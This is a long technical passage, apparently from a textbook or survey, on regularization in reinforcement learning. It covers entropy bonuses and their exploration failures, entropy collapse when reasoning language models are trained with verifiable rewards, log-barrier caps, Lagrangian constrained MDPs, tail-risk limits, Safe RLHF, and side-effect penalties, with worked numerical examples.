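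In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the probabilities in this inference leave out what the learner does not yet know. In their first example, the learner repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal odds at the start. The remaining actions all give 0.999. A sensible learner tries the second action once, because one trial reveals its reward and that knowledge is useful in every later round.

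The second action's rewards of +2 and −2 average to 0, so an entropy-regularized learner that works from expected rewards treats it as the worst action. With 100 actions and τ = 0.5, the learner picks it about once in 730 rounds, and with τ = 0.1 about once in 2.2 million. A very large τ raises the rate to one in 100, but then the learner ignores the rewards.

O'Donoghue and colleagues measured the average *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. The ideal learner has a regret of 1.5 regardless of the number of actions. The regret of soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, grows in proportion to the number of actions, even at the best setting of τ.

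The second example, DeepSea, has a reward that can be reached only through a long sequence of correct moves. The learner starts at the top left of an N × N grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, moving left carries none, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the learner reaches only by moving right every time. Choosing left or right with equal probability succeeds on average once in 2ᴺ episodes, or about once in a million for a grid of 20 rows. An entropy bonus cannot improve on this before the learner first finds the positive reward. Until then, the only rewards in its data are the penalties for moving right, so the regularized policy favours moving left, and raising τ only brings it back towards equal probabilities.

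*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, handles both examples. At the start of each episode, it draws one complete guess about the environment, with probability proportional to how plausible that guess is given the data, and follows the best policy for it until the episode ends. If the guess puts a prize in an unexplored corner, the learner goes all the way there instead of switching guesses at every step. Thompson sampling's regret in the first example is 2.

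*K-learning*, which O'Donoghue had proposed earlier, is closer to an entropy bonus. It chooses actions with the same exponential formula as soft Q-learning, but it follows a schedule for the coefficient and adds a bonus to the expected reward:

σ² β / ( 2 n(s, a) )

Here σ is a constant, β is 1/τ, and n(s, a) counts how often the learner has taken action a in state s. The bonus enters the Q-values, so an unexplored region raises the value of every state on the way to it. The regret in the first example is at most 2.2. In DeepSea, Thompson sampling and K-learning coped well with larger grids while soft Q-learning did not, both with tables of values and with small neural networks. K-learning keeps the random policy of soft Q-learning, so these results show that randomness can work but needs to come with a measure of what the learner does not know.

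The K-learning bonus also fades as the learner gathers evidence. At a fixed β, it is a hundredth as large after 100 visits as after one. An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient is as large in a state that the learner has visited a million times as in a new one, so somebody has to remove it. In DeepSea, a bonus for covering states, such as one based on the entropy of the occupancy measure, would reward the learner for visiting the cells near the right edge, which coin tosses rarely reach. But it would keep rewarding an even spread of visits after the learner has understood every cell.

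O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that entropy-regularized algorithms are easy to implement, combine well with neural networks, and perform extremely well where efficient exploration is not the bottleneck. Their paper left open how to extend K-learning to large problems. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* continues this work with a Bayesian treatment of the probability that the optimal policy visits each state and action, and uses it to generate a policy that explores.

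### Dependence on how the actions are listed

Entropy is calculated over every listed action, even if some are duplicates, so the effect of an entropy bonus depends on how the designer lists the actions. In the previous section's example, with τ = 0.5 and Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the best action has a probability of 0.55. If the designer lists the worthless action ten times under different names, that probability drops to 0.33, and the ten copies together receive 0.45. The robot has the same abilities as before, but its expected Q-value falls from 0.85 to 0.51.

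The regularized value of the state rises at the same time, from 1.30 to 1.55, because a longer list allows more entropy. In earlier states, the policy then becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to this one. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) illustrates this effect with a choice between two equally rewarding routes. The first leads straight to the end, and the second passes through a state with n interchangeable actions. Without discounting, an entropy-regularized policy takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1) whatever the entropy coefficient, so with nine interchangeable actions it does so one time in ten.

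In a larger example, the policy may never finish its task. Mohammadpour and colleagues placed a learner in a multidimensional grid, where it can move one step forward or back along any dimension and receives a penalty of 1 per step until it reaches the far corner. With τ = 0.4, soft Q-learning took a very long time to reach the corner when the grid had more than six dimensions. The threshold depends on the number of actions, because six dimensions give 12 actions and a maximum bonus of 0.4 × log 12 = 0.99 per step, just below the penalty. Seven dimensions give 14 actions and a maximum bonus of 1.06, so the bonus for moving at random exceeds the penalty.

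Their remedy is to divide the coefficient by the *range* of the regularizer, the difference between its largest and smallest possible values in a state. For entropy the range is log |A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of actions available in state s, so τ becomes τ / log |A(s)|. The maximum bonus is then τ in every state that offers a choice. In the grid, it stays below the penalty for a step for any τ below 1, regardless of the number of dimensions. In the example with two routes, the probability of the direct one becomes 1/3 for every n, rather than 1/2, because only states that offer a choice earn a bonus.

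Scaling the coefficient equalizes the range of the bonus, but the policy still depends on how the actions are listed. If the scaled coefficient is 0.5 for the original three actions, it falls to 0.22 when the list has ten copies of the worthless action, and the probability of the best action rises from 0.55 to 0.66. A KL penalty can restore the original policy exactly but, as with the doors to the two wings, the designer has to know which actions are copies to write the reference.

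Mohammadpour and colleagues also tested the adjusted coefficient on practical problems. On a suite of simulated robots with τ = 0.25, it never lowered the reward noticeably and often raised it. They also tested it on a drug design task, in which the learner builds a molecule from fragments and the number of possible additions depends on what it has built so far. Earlier researchers had left soft Q-learning out of this task because it was unstable and favoured large molecules. With the adjusted coefficient, soft Q-learning achieved a higher median reward than both the unadjusted version and a generative flow network, a method designed for such tasks, and it found many different high-quality molecules.

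### Why entropy collapses in reasoning models

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is usually the text so far and an action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word, so the list of possible actions is very long. Developers often train models to reason using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a solution to a problem, often in mathematics, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. During this training, the average entropy per token tends to fall quickly to a very low level, which researchers call *entropy collapse*.

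Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied the collapse in 11 models from four families, without a KL penalty and with three training algorithms. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Across a run, the two quantities followed a simple curve:

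R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the score on held-out problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. At zero entropy the curve reaches b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on the model's performance.

The curve describes how entropy and score change together in runs without any intervention. Higher entropy goes with a lower score along the curve, so it does not show that adding entropy would raise the score. Nor does it show that training should eliminate entropy as fast as possible, because the curve does not establish causation. A useful remedy has to move the run onto a different curve, with a higher score at the same entropy.

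Cui and colleagues also derived an explanation for the fall in entropy. The change in entropy after an update is approximately minus the covariance, over the possible tokens, between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit. Entropy therefore falls when an update reinforces a token that is already likely, and rises when it reinforces a rare one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. Moving five percentage points to the likely token lowers it to 0.20, and moving them to the rare one raises it to 0.42. In their runs the covariance stayed mostly positive, so the entropy fell. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the approximation on 44 intervals between saved versions of their models, and it predicted the direction of the change in 42.

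Other experiments point to the same tokens. *UloRL* (2025) excluded tokens in correct answers from training when the model already gave them a very high probability, and the entropy of three models rose instead of falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identified tokens with a positive advantage as the main cause of entropy collapse. It also found that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy.

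Low entropy can also stop learning. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and computes each answer's advantage relative to the group. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g answers as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the probability of a correct answer. With eight answers, fewer than 1% of groups are all correct or all wrong when p = 0.5, compared with about 92% when p = 0.01 or 0.99. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong approach to a problem will therefore rarely produce the correct answer it needs to learn from.

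### Entropy bonuses and selective clipping in reasoning models

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites Cui and colleagues for the finding that an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient does not prevent collapse. The number of tokens may be part of the reason. Suppose one token has a Q-value of 1 and 100,000 others have a Q-value of 0. With an entropy coefficient of τ = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the good token only 18% of the time. At τ = 0.05 it does so 99.98% of the time, but a solution of 1,000 such tokens still has a 19% chance of containing at least one worthless token. Training starts from a model that already gives most tokens almost no probability, and it stops well short of this optimum, so these figures show only the direction in which the bonus pushes the policy. But they suggest that the gap between a coefficient that does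 too little and one that ruins the text can be narrow.

*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly attributes the trouble to uncontrolled exploration, which vast action spaces and long solutions amplify. It adds a mask to the plain bonus to make it more targeted.

Other remedies change the update rather than the objective. Many algorithms *clip* each update, ignoring further changes to a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Within that band, a token at 80% can rise to 96% in one round, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-higher* raises the upper limit, which gives rare tokens more room to grow. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit in turn while training models on mathematics. Entropy rose without the upper limit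 and fell without the lower one.

Cui and colleagues proposed two more selective methods. *Clip-Cov* excludes from the update some of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. *KL-Cov* penalizes changes to such tokens' probabilities from their previous values. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists settings in which the penalty applies to only 0.02% of tokens. Both methods restrict the update step and add nothing permanent to the objective, so they are training aids in the sense of the first section.

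The table gives average scores in per cent for models in the Qwen2.5 family, with sizes in billions of parameters. The first two columns come from the training library verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page where Cui and colleagues summarize their results for its users, and the last two come from Yu and colleagues. The two groups used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | verl, 7B | verl, 32B | Yu and colleagues, 3B | Yu and colleagues, 7B |
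|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 24.43 | 31.69 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | not tested alone | not tested alone |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 27.75 | 28.56 (before it failed) |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 23.35 | 35.72 |

Cui and colleagues found that the selective methods beat plain GRPO at both model sizes, and by more in the larger model. The largest gains were on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where KL-Cov raised the 32B model's score on the 2024 problems from 21.8 to 36.8. Once entropy had levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov.

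Yu and colleagues did not find the same order. They trained two models with six methods on 8,000 problems. At 3B, Clip-Cov did best and KL-Cov fell below GRPO. At 7B, KL-Cov did best and Clip-Cov did worst. The ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by score at either size. But they ran each method only once, and a single AIME problem changes that benchmark's score by 3.3 percentage points, so chance could account for some of the reversals. Both comparisons test selective methods against GRPO, but neither includes a plain entropy bonus, so they don't show how a well-tuned bonus would compare.

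One run also failed outright, with the 7B model using Clip-Cov dropping from 60.8% to 0.2% on a set of mathematics problems between steps 3,600 and 4,000. It did not recover. Its answers ran on to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every attempt now failed, most groups had no variation in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely found a token to act on. Clip-Cov only restricts updates, so it could not supply the missing learning signal.

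Average entropy is a poor guide to exploration partly because it mixes different kinds of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found higher entropy per token in wrong answers than in correct ones for every method at both model sizes, so some of the entropy that a bonus preserves may be uncertainty in wrong answers. They also grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and found that every method reduced the effective number of strategies, by 0.1% to 16.3%.

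How much this loss matters depends on how people use the model. GTPO, another of the six methods, drove the entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The 3B model's accuracy with a single answer still rose from 48.6% to 61.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. This training therefore helps someone who reads one answer but hurts someone who samples 64 and can check them. The second user also wants variety among correct solutions, which a bonus on the average entropy per token does not measure.

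## Safety limits: forbidden actions, cost budgets and side effects

A safety limit has to hold in the finished policy, and sometimes from the start of training, whereas an entropy bonus can usually fade once the policy has learned its task. The form of the limit depends on what the designer knows about the danger. If a known action is risky in a known state, capping its probability may be enough. Harm that builds up over many steps needs a budget on the total. If nobody has listed the harms in advance, the penalty has to measure how much the program changes its surroundings.

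### Caps on single actions

Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8, and the designer wants the policy to take the better one at most 10% of the time, perhaps because it strains a motor. The best policy within this cap takes it exactly 10% of the time and has an expected Q-value of 0.82.

An indicator function that becomes infinite when p, the probability of the better action, exceeds 0.1 produces this policy directly. Its only values are zero and infinity, and multiplying either by τ changes nothing, so the coefficient has no effect. But an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps gets no warning from an indicator function that it is near the limit. A log barrier replaces the jump with a slope:

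h(p) = −log(0.1 − p) if p is below 0.1, and infinite otherwise

Raising p increases the expected Q-value at a rate of 0.2 and the penalty τh at a rate of τ/(0.1 − p). The two rates are equal at the optimum, where p is τ/0.2 below the cap. At τ = 0.001 the gap is 0.005, so p is 0.095 and the expected Q-value is 0.819. At τ = 0.01, p drops to 0.05, and at τ = 0.02 or above the policy never takes the action.

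As τ falls towards zero, p approaches 0.1 rather than 1, its value at the uncapped optimum. With the entropy, KL and linear penalties of the earlier sections, the policy returns to the action with the highest Q-value as the coefficient approaches zero. A barrier's coefficient controls only the safety margin, so a designer can reduce the coefficient without removing the limit.

The margin also depends on how much better the action is than the alternative. If the Q-values were 1.0 and 0.98, the same τ of 0.001 would leave a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.005. This barrier also penalizes the policy for visiting the state at all. The penalty h is 2.3 at p = 0 and 5.3 at p = 0.095, while a state without a cap has no penalty. With τ = 0.001, the weighted penalty τh is at most about 0.005 per visit, but with a larger τ the policy may avoid states that it could pass through safely. Writing the barrier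 as −log(1 − p/0.1) removes the penalty at p = 0 and leaves the slope unchanged.

A barrier works only if the policy can stay strictly below the limit. Forbidding an action completely means capping its probability at zero, and no probability can be below zero. The designer then has to use an indicator function or remove the action from the list for that state.

Zhan and colleagues tested the log barrier on a randomly generated problem with 200 states and 50 actions. They first solved the problem and picked 10 state-action pairs that the optimal policy used, so that capping their probabilities would affect the solution. A barrier with τ = 0.001 kept the probability of each of these actions below 0.1. Standard policy mirror descent, which penalizes each new policy for its distance from the previous one, stopped improving when its Q-values were still off by about 0.01. Their own version converged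 to the optimum.

The two algorithms differ in how they measure the distance between policies. The usual choice is KL divergence, which takes no account of where the caps are. Zhan and colleagues derive the distance from the regularizer itself:

D(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ∇h(q) · (p − q)

The Bregman divergence between two policies p and q is the error in predicting the regularizer h at p by extending a straight line from q, tangent to h. Close to a cap on an action's probability, the barrier in h bends sharply, so a small change in probability counts as a long distance. When this divergence measures the distance between successive policies, each round's policy is the regularized optimum for a running average of the Q-values.

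Zhan and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values, a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor in every round, regardless of the number of states and actions. For γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1/τ, the factor is 0.95, so reducing the bound a hundredfold takes about 90 rounds. If the Q-values are only estimates, the error falls at the same rate until it reaches a level that depends on how accurate they are. The earlier guarantee of this rate for the standard method required a form of strong convexity that log barriers lack. The experiment averaged five runs on a problem small enough for a table of values, so it does not show how much the choice of distance matters for a neural network.

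A cap also applies to each visit separately. If the robot takes a risky action with probability 0.1 on each visit, it has an 88% chance of taking it at least once in 20 visits. A designer who can accept one occurrence a day but not five needs a limit on the daily total.

### Budgets for cumulative cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit b to the ordinary decision problem:

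maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b

V_r and V_c are the expected discounted sums of rewards and costs. The cost might count near misses, units of energy or words in an answer, and a problem can have several costs with a limit for each. This formulation is appealing because the designer chooses the limit b in meaningful units, such as near misses per day. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that penalty weights have no straightforward relation to the cost of the final policy, and that tuning them can be as hard as solving the learning problem.

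Most algorithms nevertheless use a weight internally and adjust it automatically. They combine reward and cost in the *Lagrangian*

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ ( V_c(π) − b )

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ stays fixed, maximizing L is the same as training on the reward r − λc, the kind of linear penalty that amounts to a changed reward. After each round, the algorithm measures the cost and updates the multiplier with step size η:

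λ ← max( 0, λ + η (measured cost − b) )

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget, but never below zero.

For example, suppose a robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 10 per trip, or slowly, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The average cost must not exceed 5. The best policy within this limit drives fast on half the trips and earns an average reward of 7. If the cost is instead subtracted from the reward with a fixed weight λ, a fast trip scores 10 − 10λ and a slow trip scores 4. When λ is below 0.6, the best policy always drives fast and has twice the permitted cost. When λ is above 0.6, it always drives slowly and earns 3 less than the limit would have allowed. At exactly 0.6, every mixture of fast and slow trips scores the same.

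The multiplier update doesn't settle on the mixture either. Starting from zero with η = 0.05, λ rises to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 while the robot drives fast. One slow round then lowers it to 0.5, one fast round raises it back to 0.75, and this cycle repeats forever. The averages over many rounds are correct, with a reward of 7 and a cost of 5. But an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a robot that either always drives fast or always drives slowly.

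### What a zero duality gap guarantees

For any λ, the maximum value of L is an upper bound on the best reward within the limit, because the λ term subtracts nothing from the reward of a policy that stays within budget. In the example, this bound is 10 − 5λ up to λ = 0.6 and 4 + 5λ beyond it. The lowest bound is 7, at λ = 0.6, and the best mixture achieves exactly 7. The *duality gap*, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the limit, is therefore zero here.

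Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. This is not obvious, because a policy's value is not a concave function of its action probabilities. Their proof uses the occupancy measure, which is the expected share of time a policy spends on each state and action. If a robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected shares are the average of the two policies' shares, and some single policy produces the same shares. Reward and cost are linear in those shares, so that single policy's expected reward and cost are also the averages of the two policies' values.

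The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. In the example, it is 4 + 0.6b for a limit b between 0 and 10. The slope, 0.6, equals the critical multiplier, so the multiplier is the extra reward earned by relaxing the limit by one unit.

The result still holds approximately when a neural network represents the policy. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε, its shares of time differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. However, the result can fail when the designer requires the limit to hold across a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is zero if the transition probability is known but positive if it can lie anywhere between two bounds.

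Even with a zero gap, knowing the right multiplier may not be enough to find the right policy. At λ = 0.6, the best mixture maximizes L, but so does always driving fast. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why such ties are common. With fixed multipliers, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but the constrained problem often has only random solutions. Those solutions are also optimal at the right multipliers, so they must tie with a deterministic policy.

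One example is a robot that patrols two rooms connected by a hall. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hall, where it can never stay for two steps in a row. Choosing between the two available moves by a coin toss solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. If the robot is instead trained with a reward of 1 for each step in the hall and a fixed weight for each step in a room, its behavior depends on the weights. If both are below 1, it spends half its time in the hall, which leaves too little for the rooms. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays in that room forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy gets the same score, so training does not favor a policy that meets the requirements.

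A strictly convex regularizer can break such ties. Suppose the delivery robot chooses its speed once per trip, and the objective includes an entropy bonus on that choice with τ = 1. The probability of driving fast then falls smoothly as λ rises. For a limit of 3, the robot should drive fast on 30% of trips, which a multiplier λ of about 0.685 achieves. In larger problems the bonus also makes other choices more random, so it usually lowers the reward somewhat.

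Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose instead to keep updating the multiplier after training. They treat λ as part of the state, so the policy takes both the current situation and the current λ as inputs, and they train it on many values of λ. When the policy is in use, the program continues to measure its performance and update λ, which records how far the robot has fallen behind on each requirement. The patrolling robot stays in one room until its deficit in the other grows large enough, then moves. Under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet all the limits with probability one, and the reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can differ from a requirement. A smaller step size η therefore brings the reward closer to the optimum.

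Keeping the multiplier λ as an input to the policy during use also shortens delays. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the patrol robot by the ordinary method, the multiplier for one room passed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not change its behavior until about 390,000, because it had to relearn what to do. A policy that takes λ as an input changes its behavior as soon as λ passes the critical value.

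In a larger test, a simulated robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. These requirements took up only half the robot's time, and the task had no other reward to maximize, so the test does not show how much reward the method loses when limits are tight. The guarantee covers long-run averages, so the robot may stay out of a region for a long time before it returns.

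### Violations and lost reward in practice

Multipliers also fluctuate because they respond late. Control engineers call the ordinary update integral control, since λ is a running total of past violations. λ keeps rising until the cost has dropped to the limit, and by then it is too high. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) added terms for the current violation and how fast it is changing. They reported the best results at that time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

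Later work casts doubt on how far this solves the problem. *Saute RL*, a 2022 paper on limits that hold in every run, found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, despite considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that both methods still oscillate and frequently exceed their limits. Their own update, which estimates and compensates for disturbances, cut the number of violations by up to 74%, though this is their own best-case figure. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), several existing multiplier methods earned fairly high rewards on a button-pressing task and a running task but went well over their cost limits.

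Some algorithms restrict each update instead of using a multiplier. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) looks for the best new policy that is close to the current one and meets the limit. If none exists, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows how this recovery step can permanently exclude a good solution. Suppose the delivery robot's only reward lies beyond the yard, the yard has a dangerous exit and a safe one, and the limit is zero. Early in training, the robot sometimes takes the dangerous exit, so entering the yard raises the expected cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of entering, although the robot could learn to enter and always leave safely. If the initial policy enters the yard 30% of the time, the final one collects at most 30% of the achievable reward.

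Wagner and colleagues change the update so that each round must achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room for the policy to learn the safe exit. They prove that an idealized version reaches zero cost, and the highest reward possible at zero cost, when there are finitely many states and actions. The practical version uses approximations and has only a weaker guarantee of local improvement.

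Benchmark results differ on which family of methods is best. *GUARD* (2023) found multiplier methods the safest overall, although they struggled to learn tasks with robot arms. Methods like CPO kept rewards close to those of unconstrained learning but were less safe on more complex robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which uses planning problems from operations research, found no algorithm that was best at both earning reward and satisfying constraints. On these problems, multipliers worked better with small, restricted policy updates than in algorithms that reuse old data. Including a limit in a method's objective therefore does not guarantee that the method will respect it, so a designer has to measure both cost and reward on the task at hand.

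### Average limits and rare severe harm

A policy can meet its cost limit and still be dangerous, because the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose a robot causes no damage on 99% of trips and damage with a cost of 500 on the rest. Its average cost per trip is 5, the same as that of a robot that causes a scratch with a cost of 5 on every trip. Both robots meet a limit of 5 in a constrained Markov decision process.

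A *tail-risk limit* applies to the worst outcomes instead. A common version uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of trips, such as the worst 10%. The first robot's CVaR is 50, so a limit of 5 rules it out, while the second robot's is still 5. But the same limit would allow damage of 500 on one trip in a thousand. For a rare accident of a given size, averaging over the worst tenth of trips rather than all of them makes the limit ten times stricter, but can still allow the accident.

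*Saute RL* adds the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs down. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) explains that Saute RL's penalty becomes infinite once the budget is used up, which makes the limit apply to every run instead of the average. The 2026 paper itself uses a bounded penalty, because this lets it prove bounds on both lost reward and constraint violations.

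The table shows safety costs per episode from *Saute RL*, measured while different methods trained a simulated car. Nine out of ten episodes had a safety cost no higher than the 90% quantile, and 99 out of 100 had one no higher than the 99% quantile.

| Method | Mean | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
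| Multiplier with added control terms | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR limit | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The control terms lowered the mean cost compared with the ordinary multiplier but raised the 99% quantile from about 64 to 83. With the CVaR limit, at least nine episodes in ten had no cost, but about one in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more. Some episodes were harmful even in the last row, despite its zeros. If at most 1% of episodes had any cost and the mean was 0.22, those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22. The methods' scores on the driving task ranged from 2.72 to 2.96, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so the experiment shows no clear loss of performance from the stricter limits.

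Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit makes no sense if any violation is a catastrophe. Research on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, commonly permits a cost of 25. They object that this turns a safety requirement into a tuning parameter, and they set the limit to zero instead. Since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability, so limiting the average also limits every run. However, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. A finite test also cannot confirm that violations have zero probability. After 1,000 trips without an accident, the true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

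In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied a limit on harm to language models. They asked people to judge separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful. They then trained one model to predict helpfulness, which served as the reward, and another to predict harm, which served as the cost, with a multiplier to weight the cost against the reward. Because the judgements are separate, people don't have to decide how much helpfulness outweighs a given harm, and the developer can change the limit on harm without collecting new judgements. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation set dropped from 53% to under 3%.

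In that system, safe answers have negative costs and harmful ones have positive costs, and the limit applies to the average cost. If 99 answers score −1 and one scores +50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Very safe answers to ordinary questions can therefore offset a dangerous one. Counting negative costs as zero before averaging would prevent this, but a limit above zero would still permit occasional harmful answers.

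### Stronger regularization where experience is thin

A learner that discovers what is harmful only through experience has to cause some harm before it can learn to avoid it. This is acceptable in a simulator but not when the program sets a patient's insulin dose. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) addresses such cases with a regularizer whose strength varies from state to state.

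Their program combines two sources of actions. A conventional controller uses an approximate model of the system to look several steps ahead and choose an action that keeps the system within safe bounds. A reinforcement learner proposes its own action from experience. The program takes a weighted average:

action = β(s) × controller's action + (1 − β(s)) × learner's action

On average, this combined action best balances closeness to the learner's action against closeness to the controller's, with a weight of β/(1 − β) on closeness to the controller's. The weight is 99 at β = 0.99 and 1 at β = 0.5. Training starts with β near 1 everywhere and lowers it in states where the learner's action leads to a higher estimated return. Rarely visited states contribute little to these updates, so the controller's action continues to dominate there.

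Tian and colleagues tested the method in simulations of two blood-glucose problems, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. They counted failures, such as a dangerous glucose level, in the first 100 training episodes and averaged the counts over five runs. Their method had no failures in any of the four problems. CPO failed in 8 episodes in the simpler glucose problem, 72.4 in the harder one, all 100 in the reactor and 21.8 with the pole. CPO was at a disadvantage because it started without the approximate model that the new method used, so Tian and colleagues also tested CPO after training it on that model. This reduced its failures but did not eliminate them.

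The conventional controller alone also had no failures, so the combination's safety comes from it. After training, the combined program outperformed the controller alone, and it matched or exceeded an unconstrained learner in all four problems. Its safety depends on the quality of the model. In the simpler glucose problem, failures appeared when two of the simulated patient's parameters both fell to three-eighths of the model's estimates or less, and the controller caused all of these failures.

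Averaging actions can be risky even if both sources are reliable. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. This regularizer is meant for safety but works like a training aid, because β falls to zero wherever the learner reaches the optimal policy. There, the reward has to discourage dangerous actions without the controller's help.

### Side effects that nobody has listed

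Caps, budgets and controllers all require somebody to specify what counts as harm. The reward for a task rarely accounts for everything the program should leave alone. A robot rewarded only for deliveries has no incentive to avoid knocking over a plant, and no designer can list every such object. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover the unlisted cases with a general measure of how much an action changes the environment.

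Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed one such measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the program a set of auxiliary rewards that need not have anything to do with its task, and have it learn how well it could do at each. The reward in training is then

r(s, a) − τ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the program could achieve under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is large if an action greatly increases or decreases what the program could achieve. It uses the absolute value because a program that gains the ability to do many new things may also be dangerous.

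Suppose a robot can reach a customer by pushing a crate into a corner, for a reward of 1.0, or by driving around it, for 0.9. Two auxiliary rewards are for moving the crate to a shelf and for reaching a window. If the robot does nothing, the Q-values for these rewards are 10 and 8. Pushing the crate into the corner makes it hard to retrieve and lowers the first value to 6, so the penalty is 4/18, or 0.22. Driving around it lowers the second value to 7.6, for a penalty of 0.02. With τ = 1, pushing scores 0.78 and driving around scores 0.88. The robot drives around the crate whenever τ is above 0.5, even though neither the task nor the penalty includes a rule about protecting crates.

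For fixed auxiliary Q-values, this penalty assigns a fixed number to each state and action, so it is linear in the policy, like the energy charge in the first section. It is useful because the program computes the charges itself from the auxiliary rewards.

The first tests used small grids. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, which has large, randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow, spread and die. With only one auxiliary reward, generated at random, the program still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects of ordinary training, with a modest loss of efficiency. This may be because an action that disrupts much of a level changes the value of almost any goal there. The result does not show that one random reward would protect a particular object that people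 care about.

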